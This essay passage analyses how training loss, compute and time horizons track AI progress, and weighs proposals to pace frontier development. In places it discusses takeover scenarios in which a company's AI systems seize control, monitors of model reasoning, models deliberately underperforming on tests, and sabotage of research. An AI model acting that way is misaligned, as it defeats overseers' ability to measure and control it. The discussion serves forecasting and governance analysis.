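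There is still a good case for watching loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argues that the industry's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge body of text. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) is struck by how well loss still correlates with how good models seem in practice, but he points out that it measures next-token prediction, not success at a task.

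### Equal loss, unequal ability

OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 eleven months apart, and the two models have about the same loss. Epoch AI scores o3 at 147 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, about twenty points above GPT-4o. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year, so at that pace a twenty-point gain would have taken more than three years.

AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes how OpenAI makes its reasoning models by training base models further. The published losses leave out whatever this later training adds. According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets the model apply it.

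The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Mowshowitz infers that nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. The comparison is a little uncertain because OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. Still, anyone tracking only loss would have missed most of what changed in the models.

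Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the same effect in 19 open reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He predicted each model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Together these explained 90% of the variation, so loss is still useful. But at equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or a mixture of other writing.

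Loss can also make a model look worse than it is. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text that contains a Z, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

Average loss also doesn't show which tokens a model has improved on. Suppose a program has 1,000 tokens, and ten of them determine whether it works. If a new model raises the probability of each of those ten from 10% to 90%, the average loss falls by 0.022, about as much as the loss of OpenAI's models used to fall in a year. The chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to 35%. Another model could achieve the same fall in loss by raising the probability of each of the other 990 tokens by about 2%, for example from 40% to 41%, without getting any better at writing programs that work.

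### Tasks with a hundred steps

On long tasks, small gains in per-step reliability produce large gains in usefulness. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰. That is about 0.6% when p is 0.95, 37% when p is 0.99, and 90% when p is 0.999. An increase of about five percentage points in measured single-step accuracy would therefore turn a useless product into a dependable one for a customer who needs the whole task done.

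The following figures show what happens when the error rate repeatedly halves.

| Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 4% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 2% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.25% | 78% | 277 steps |

If each halving takes six months, the last column doubles every six months. The same models' success rate on the 100-step task stays below 2% for the first six months and then climbs to 61% over the next eighteen.

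The calculation leaves out real agents' ability to notice and correct their mistakes. An agent that makes errors on 5% of steps but catches and repairs four-fifths of them has an effective error rate of 1%, so its success rate on the long task rises from 0.6% to 37%. A developer who teaches a model to check its own work could sharply raise its success rate on long tasks without making it any better at individual steps.

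People can repair mistakes too, which helps the gradualist's case. If a person can correct up to two errors per task, an AI with a 5% error rate gives a usable result 12% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate does so 92% of the time. The threshold is still fairly steep, but it comes earlier, and weaker systems are useful before they can work alone.

### How the choice of units shapes the curve

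METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, resembles the last column of that table. *How to game the METR plot* describes how METR estimates it, by assuming that success follows a logistic curve:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the AI's time horizon, and b determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The essay argues that under this assumption, a new model that solves one more task is almost guaranteed to continue the exponential trend. METR also tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. These choices can make progress look smoother than it was, but they don't determine when each model came out, so the speed of the trend is still a real finding.

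*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes the assumption that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. In its data, from 228 tasks and 26 AIs, the curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for an AI, although some take people fifteen times as long as others. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. An AI that improved steadily would pass quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

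Capability indexes have units of their own. Ho and colleagues combined benchmarks without assuming how ability changes with time or training compute, so a straight trend in their scores would not result from such an assumption. But the size of one point still depends on their statistical model, the same weakness that made METR's estimates for Anthropic vary so widely.

The choice of tasks also matters. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on research work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can't check whether a research direction was a good choice, so forecasters can't use a smooth curve for programming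 tasks to predict when AI will be able to run a whole research project.

### Predicting which abilities will appear

When OpenAI published its chart, Yudkowsky objected that nobody on Earth had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". OpenAI might have used a scaling law to predict how much compute it needed to reach a loss of 0.76, but it could not have used one to predict that models would begin to do research mathematics at that loss. OpenAI's own forecast of what comes next is broad. The company expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

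Researchers had a version of this argument in 2022 and 2023. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if models performed no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improved sharply. Their examples included multi-step reasoning and specialized coding. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might be an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. If a model's accuracy on each digit of a five-digit answer rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 59%. A test that gave credit for each digit would show a gentler improvement.

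This explanation accounts for many of the jumps, but they still matter to people who need the whole answer to be correct. A bank can't use an account balance with four correct digits out of five. The right metric depends on how someone will use the result, and pass-or-fail scoring is often closer to that use.

Later work went beyond asking whether emergence is real. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers attribute the apparent jumps to predictable improvement in learning from examples in the prompt, combined with training to follow instructions. It also finds that other studies use "emergent" for anything a model can do without explicit training, whether or not the ability appears suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt transitions in small models, so such transitions may not require a large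 model.

The findings most useful to forecasters connect abilities to loss. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes research from 2024 in which abilities tracked pretraining loss more closely than parameter count, and often appeared once loss fell below a threshold. Another study, covering 31 models and 12 benchmarks, found a correlation of about −0.95 between scores and loss measured per character. Researchers have also used loss on one dataset to predict loss on another, at up to about twenty times the original training compute.

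This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. Once a test exists and some models have begun to pass it, forecasters can estimate how better models will score. But he is worried about abilities that nobody has tested or that no existing model has, and those are much harder to forecast.

Gradualists can reply that the economy contains many tasks with different thresholds. Suppose task lengths range from one step to a million and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. That range covers about twenty doublings, so each halving of the error rate brings another 5% of tasks within reach. Each task still has a fairly sharp threshold, but the number within reach rises steadily. This may be why average benchmark scores follow loss so well.

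The reply is weaker if many valuable tasks share a threshold, or if one task matters far more than the rest. AI research is the obvious candidate. If AI suddenly became able to do all of it, algorithms could start improving much faster, and AI would then cross the thresholds for the remaining tasks in quick succession.

### A laboratory with ten times the compute

People have to deal with whoever controls a model as well as with the model itself. Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much training compute as its rivals and uses the same methods. Their models all lie on the same curve, so a plot of loss against compute shows nothing unusual. But with the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, the leader's loss is 11% lower than its rivals'. On OpenAI's scale, that gap is about two-thirds of the distance from GPT-4 to the model that made the mathematical discoveries. At the 2025 rates, the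 rivals would need almost eleven months to reach the leader's present position.

Released models can understate the gap. Cotra and Denain could plot an unreleased OpenAI model because OpenAI chose to include it in its figures, and Mowshowitz notes that it lies well beyond GPT-6.2. If a company withholds its best model for six months at the 2025 pace of progress, its internal systems have about 3.7 times the effective compute of its newest product. Smaller companies and governments that depend on released products are behind by that factor, even if rival laboratories are not.

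The leader can also run more copies. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as running a model, so the chips that trained a model on 10 trillion tokens in three months could generate up to 30 trillion tokens in the next three. At Chan and colleagues' figure of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's working day, that would match about 670,000 researchers working every day for those three months. The real number would be lower, because chips usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

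A lab with ten times as many chips as its rivals could run ten times as many copies of the same model. If it instead used its extra training compute for a larger model and more data, scaling both by the same factor, its model would be about 3.2 times as large. It could then run about 3.2 times as many copies as its rivals, and each copy would be better.

Extra compute can also make up for poor reliability if a computer can check the results. If an AI completes a hard task 0.6% of the time and its attempts are independent, 390 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A rival with the same model and a tenth of the runtime compute can make only 39 attempts, which give a 21% chance. Both actors are at the same point on the compute curve, but the one with more runtime compute is far more likely to complete the task.

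The advantage is much smaller when answers can't be checked. Two or three of 390 unverified answers would be right, and somebody would have to find them. Extra runtime compute should therefore widen the gap between actors most in areas like programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and least in areas that depend on judgment.

### Kokotajlo's argument for a decisive lead

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths would let it take over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) explains that people associated it with sudden takeoff because an AI that quickly became superhuman could gain such an advantage before anyone could respond. Gradualists often conclude that steady progress would prevent this, because rivals would always be close behind and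 could unite against the leader.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, accepted the gradualist's premise but disputed that conclusion. He started from Christiano's description of the future as the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, and put the chance that a single project would be able to take over such a world at 30% or more.

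He began with military history, arguing that several times in the past three centuries the strongest country could have beaten the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships made those steamships obsolete. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and a lead of about four months when it is a hundred times faster, and leads of that length are common in technology.

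Kokotajlo argued, against a common objection, that a project could take the lead without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Every project can use public ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead of each of the others, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. He also expected leaks to speed up less than research, since people and institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

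Some of this history is doubtful. Germany's army of 1939 depended on fuel, trade and factories that didn't exist in 1910, so it might have been unable to keep operating if moved to that year. Kokotajlo's numbers are also generous. In his scenario, the leader's advantage narrows to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would be worth only 5 to 50 years. It would reach thirty years only if progress were at least sixty times faster.

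Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project is 100 ideas ahead and its rivals find 100 ideas a year, its lead is one year. If the rivals start finding 1,000 a year, that lead shrinks to about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the project must increase its stock of secret ideas tenfold, to 1,000.

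Whether it can do so depends on where the faster progress comes from. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and effective compute is growing 13.5-fold a year, so the leader has 1.9 times its rival's effective compute. Now suppose progress becomes ten times as fast. If each laboratory speeds up through its own AI researchers and its own secret ideas, the rival follows the same path three months later. The leader's advantage then grows to about 670-fold, enough to cross most of Davidson's median gap between partial and full automation. If the speed-up comes from public ideas that help both equally, the advantage stays at 1.9-fold and the lead shrinks to nine days.

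Kokotajlo thinks the public share would be large in a gradual takeoff, and concludes that an automatic force works against any one leader. But he thinks a single corporation doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. A software intelligence explosion inside one company would fit this description better than the Industrial Revolution does, because the AI researchers and most of their discoveries would stay in the same building.

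Companies do hoard ideas, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment. OpenAI instead published its losses, and Pachocki acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. But those figures don't reveal how OpenAI achieved them. The chess team with twenty years of secret software also shows that rivals with more hardware can sometimes make up for missing ideas.

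In a reply that Kokotajlo quotes, Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress accelerated. He doubts that a corporation could do the same. Kokotajlo answers that a corporation wouldn't need to fight its government, because it might gain control of the government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism. In most of the cases he has in mind, the company's own AI systems have already taken over the company.

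### Progress in physical technology

Even an enormous lead in AI may not change much outside the data center for some time. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three forecasts that people tend to make together: that AI will automate AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Compute curves are relevant mainly to the first two. Electricity and the internet took decades to change how people lived, and training loss cannot show whether superintelligence would do so faster.

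In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposes using the speed of progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, as a measure for the third forecast. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. She then asks how many years' worth of progress the fields would make in each calendar year, compared with the average human pace of the past twenty years.

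On the fast view, AI improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The AI then produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, the feedback loop requires machines that can build chips, power plants and other machines, so physical changes begin before AI can do all of science. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect neither, and think automated science would modestly speed up research or merely keep it from slowing down.

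We can use her yardstick to measure how much a lead between countries matters. If one country has such AI six months before its rivals, and technology then advances at ten times the old pace, the country gains a five-year lead. At 1.5 times the old pace, it gains nine months, which would seldom decide a war. A thirty-year lead, which Kokotajlo considers decisive, would require a sixtyfold speed-up.

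A speed-up that large requires much more than fast thinking. Suppose half the time in a typical engineering project goes to thinking and half to building and testing. If AI made the thinking instantaneous, the project would finish only twice as fast. For it to finish sixty times as fast, building and testing would also have to go thirty times as fast. AI could help by designing better experiments, replacing some with simulations and directing robots to run many at once, but nobody knows how much time this would save.

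In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) observes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion. An AI model had by then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, by Patel's account, but the world economy was still growing at roughly its usual pace.

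His doubt is worth taking seriously. AI could transform the economy without becoming much smarter than people, because companies can add AI workers by building data centers. A vastly smarter AI might also achieve less than its intelligence suggests in areas where data are scarce or tiny errors make long forecasts impossible. Cotra would reply that the speed of takeoff still determines how much time people have to adapt, and whether a few months' lead is harmless or decisive.

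Economic output can at least suggest an upper limit on what an actor would need to take control. One commenter on Kokotajlo's review argued that an AI controlling more than half of world output could probably take over by direct force. Kokotajlo expects that far less might be enough. He would prefer to list the particular skills that could give someone control, such as persuasion, and find a measure for each. A company that used AI to gain control of a government through lobbying would need no new batteries, materials or spacecraft, so Cotra's yardstick might show nothing unusual until after the company had succeeded.

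## Where compute measures help: forecasts and limits on development

Forecasters can use a model that includes compute to work out what would happen if chip factories fell behind or governments restricted training, because compute is one of the causes of progress. A trend line plotted against the date is little help with these questions. Compute is also physical. Auditors can count chips, and large data centers take years to plan and build, so forecasters get far more notice of a change in compute than of a new idea.

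### Forecasting a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask how METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, would grow if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, and E is now the compute that a company uses for experiments. The second equation is the standard one for research, with experiment compute as the only input. Taking growth rates of the first equation gives

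g_Y = (slope of F) × (g_C + g_A)

where the slope is the percentage rise in time horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute.

The next step is to link g_A to compute. When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a rate set by the returns parameter, r = λ/β:

g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the rate of the total, g_R. Then

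g_Y = (slope of F) × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

The slope of F could still change as models improve. But between 2019 and 2025 time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which is possible in this model only if the slope stayed constant. If it remains constant, time horizons grow in proportion to compute:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

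Time horizons had been doubling every 7 months. If the growth rate of compute halved, they would double every 14.

The model also predicts that among AI models built with the same methods, time horizon and training compute form a straight line on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which come in several sizes. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat at the high end of compute, perhaps because the largest Llama models had trained on the same text as the smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95%. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and the line shows some sign of bending.

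The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections to estimate future compute. Compute growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, AI with a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. If the AI must succeed 80% of the time, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implies.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. Suppose time horizons double every 7 months for the first 28 months and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives 14 months later than it would have without the slowdown, and one ten doublings away arrives 42 months later.

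The dates in this forecast are now outdated. *METR time horizons now 10x year* puts the doubling time for newer models at about 3.5 months, half the figure that Whitfill and colleagues used. The speedup also casts doubt on their derivation, which depends on steady growth in time horizons. Reinforcement learning may have changed how much a given amount of compute adds to the time horizon, and the main model leaves out research done by AI, which has already begun.

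### Forecasts with AI researchers

Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out labor rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. In an appendix, they replace experiment compute, E, with the mixture E^(1−φ) × L^φ, where L is research labor and φ is its weight. Their main result still holds if labor and compute grow at similar rates, and they find it plausible that the two would slow down together.

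AI researchers run on chips, so they tie labor to compute more closely than human researchers do. If AI does all the research, the amount of labor is proportional to the chips that run it multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is then g_R + g_A. Putting this into the appendix's equation gives

g_A = r × g_R / (1 − φr)

The following figures use r = 1 and equal weights for labor and experiments. Human staff grow 2.4-fold a year in the first two rows. Compute grows at half its 2025 rate in the second and fourth rows.

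| Who does the research | Compute growth per year | Algorithmic efficiency growth per year | Time to cross a factor of 100 in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5× | 3.3× | 1.7 years |
| People | 2.1× | 2.3× | 2.9 years |
| AI | 4.5× | 20× | 1.0 years |
| AI | 2.1× | 4.5× | 2.0 years |

Progress is faster with AI researchers, but it also depends more on chips. A company with human researchers can partly offset a compute slowdown by continuing to hire, but when AI does the research, halving the growth rate of compute halves the pace of progress.

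The proportionality holds only after a delay. With λ at 1, algorithmic progress gets halfway to its new long-run pace in about five and a half months if compute grows at the 2025 rate, and in about eleven months if it grows at half that rate. Researchers would keep finding improvements fairly quickly for a while after compute growth slowed.

This holds only while φr is below 1. Above that, algorithmic progress accelerates even with no new chips, and the forecast fails. With φ at 0.5, that would require an r above 2, which is higher than the central estimates for computer vision and language models but well within the uncertainty. If labor mattered more than experiments, with φ at 0.8, r would only have to exceed 1.25.

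### Limits on compute

The features that make compute useful to forecasters also make it attractive to regulators. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observes that AI laws in the United States, Europe and China are largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs are the way to more capable AI. In early 2025, he saw growing evidence that pretraining was reaching a limit and that companies were turning to reasoning models instead. OpenAI's losses have since fallen faster than ever, so pretraining had not reached a limit.

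Fast progress can come from a much larger training run, better pretraining methods, more reinforcement learning, or AI doing the research. The main proposals for slowing development cover different routes:

| Rule | Much larger run | Better pretraining methods | More reinforcement learning | AI doing the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on pretraining compute | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limit on all research compute | Yes | Slows it | Slows it | Slows it |
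| Limit on pretraining loss | Yes | Yes | No | Only gains in pretraining |
| Limit on a capabilities index | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only gains in tested skills |
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | No | Only if AI found them | No | Yes |
| Waiting period for new models | No | No | No | Partly |

A cap on the compute in a single pretraining run is the easiest rule to check, but it becomes looser every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a developer who needs 10²⁶ operations today will need about 10²⁵ in two years to train an equally good model. To keep the permitted performance constant, a regulator would have to cut the cap to a third of its level each year, or to a tenth if efficiency grows tenfold annually, which is Ho's best guess.

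Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and many far fewer. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, he said these included models that had advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ operations would have missed them. His statement also makes Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ for Mythos Preview look high, although he said only "most", so Mythos Preview could be an exception.

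The growth of training after pretraining adds to the problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating training data, and current rules often leave this compute out. Even if a regulator counted every stage of training, a developer could still reach the same capability with less compute by using better methods.

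A broader rule would limit the share of its chips that a company can use to improve its models. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work, which would discourage them from disguising ordinary research as safety research.

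The limit covers AI systems doing research as well as training runs, since both need chips. But a fixed share reduces the compute available for research without changing its long-run growth rate. If a company had been using half its chips to improve its models, a 5% limit would immediately cut that compute by nine-tenths. If the company's total compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, its research compute would return to the old amount in about eighteen months. Lifland and colleagues therefore want regulators to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. If φr is above 1, progress could accelerate even with only 5% of compute going to research.

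Regulators would also have to decide what counts as improving a model. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that stays effective when companies relabel their work and that experts can apply without much disagreement. They would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up progress. They treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable when AIs do the research, because running many of them takes a lot of compute, but a person can have a valuable idea without using any.

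### Limits on loss and capability

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed limiting a model's performance rather than its inputs. Developers would agree on a level of pretraining loss, along with other measurements, and would not go below it until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. He wants each limit to have a concrete condition for lifting it, such as having a successor to current monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Further limits would follow.

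He argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so loss can serve as a common measure of general intelligence no matter how much of the research AI does. A limit on loss applies equally whether a model improves through a larger training run, a better algorithm or cleaner data. For this reason, a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz considers loss much better than compute alone.

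Loss has practical advantages too. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can estimate a large run's loss from smaller runs, so they could tell beforehand whether it would cross a limit. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

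The timing of any limit depends on the pace of progress in calendar time. At the pace that Cotra and Denain measured before February 2026, OpenAI would need nearly three years to go from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70, where it expects further transformative abilities. At the later pace, this would take less than five months. A limit that seemed to leave years for safety research could become binding before the next few models came out.

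Kaplan's December response sets out three drawbacks of a loss limit, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) describes with his figures. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index to o3's 149, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

His second objection is that developers could very easily evade the limit by changing how they train a model so that its measured loss gets worse while its abilities stay the same. Pachocki's proposal to include other measurements would make this harder, but an auditor would need access to the training process to be confident that developers hadn't manipulated the loss figure.

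Third, a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token and makes its models look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring loss per byte would fix that, but the companies would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. Mowshowitz thinks comparing one company's own models would be useful enough to begin with.

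A loss limit can also lead to a sudden jump when it is lifted. If developers stopped at the limit for a year but kept buying chips and improving their methods at the 2025 rates, they could train a model with 13.5 times as much effective compute as soon as the limit was lifted. Lorica reports that Anthropic has a similar concern that companies could spend the time finding better ways to train. Pachocki's plan for successive limits would help if the limits were close together, because developers would then have to stop and test models at intermediate levels.

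Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An overall capability score reflects gains from reinforcement learning. But developers can't know the score until they have trained the model, and a model might deliberately do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest including private benchmarks so that companies can't train for them.

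Such limits would have to apply before a company released a model. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's latest chart includes unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model. A company could use a model like that for months to speed up its research without releasing it.

### Rules written in calendar time

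As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress has two conditions. The pace of progress must have doubled or be expected to double, and there must be a plausible case that automated research, rather than extra compute, is the cause.

The first condition concerns performance over time, which is what outsiders experience, and the second makes good use of compute measurements. Together they would identify a software intelligence explosion even if every model stayed on the old curve of performance against effective compute.

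It would miss an equally fast takeoff with a different cause. If a company gathered a hundred times as many chips for one run, its progress might far exceed the required rate, but it would not meet the second condition. The same would be true of a sudden human discovery. The first condition also depends on the units of the capabilities index, as METR's estimates do.

Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 stock-market filing in which the company explains that it relied on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In a document published with Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before, the company wrote that it believed, with some uncertainty, that this particular model had not met the threshold. Both judgments can be right, since progress can be fast across a series of models without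 any one of them being responsible. Counting expected models also lets the company act before several more models have confirmed the trend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei rejects a general pause but wants legal speed limits that act directly on the feedback loop, to prevent full self-improvement. He recommends that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may extend, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security.

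Ord's proof about generation times implies that a fixed wait per generation rules out a vertical asymptote but still permits extremely fast growth. If every generation doubled algorithmic efficiency and took no time apart from the wait, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations and a 67-millionfold gain in a year. A 60-day wait would allow six generations and a 64-fold gain, and a 90-day wait four generations and a 16-fold gain. Training time would reduce these gains, but a generation could also bring more than one doubling, which would increase them.

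*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing development might add a year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits add up to only twelve weeks.

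One advantage of a wait over a compute cap is that it becomes stricter as progress speeds up. At the 2025 pace, a model 60 days behind the newest one has about two-thirds of its effective compute. If progress became ten times as fast, the newest model would have 72 times the effective compute of one 60 days behind it, so researchers would give up far more by using the older model. A compute cap would become looser, because better algorithms let developers do more with the permitted compute.

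Lifland and colleagues propose a stronger version, in which companies could use a model for AI research only after about nine months. At the 2025 pace, the models doing AI research would have about one-seventh of the newest model's effective compute. People would also have more time to study a model before it could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

Neither version stops people from making discoveries, training larger models or expanding reinforcement learning. Anthropic's commitment begins when a model finishes training, so its effect depends partly on whether researchers may use unfinished versions during a months-long training run. The commitment also covers only research that aims to improve future models' capabilities, which leaves the company to decide whether a project such as making coding agents more reliable counts as safety work.
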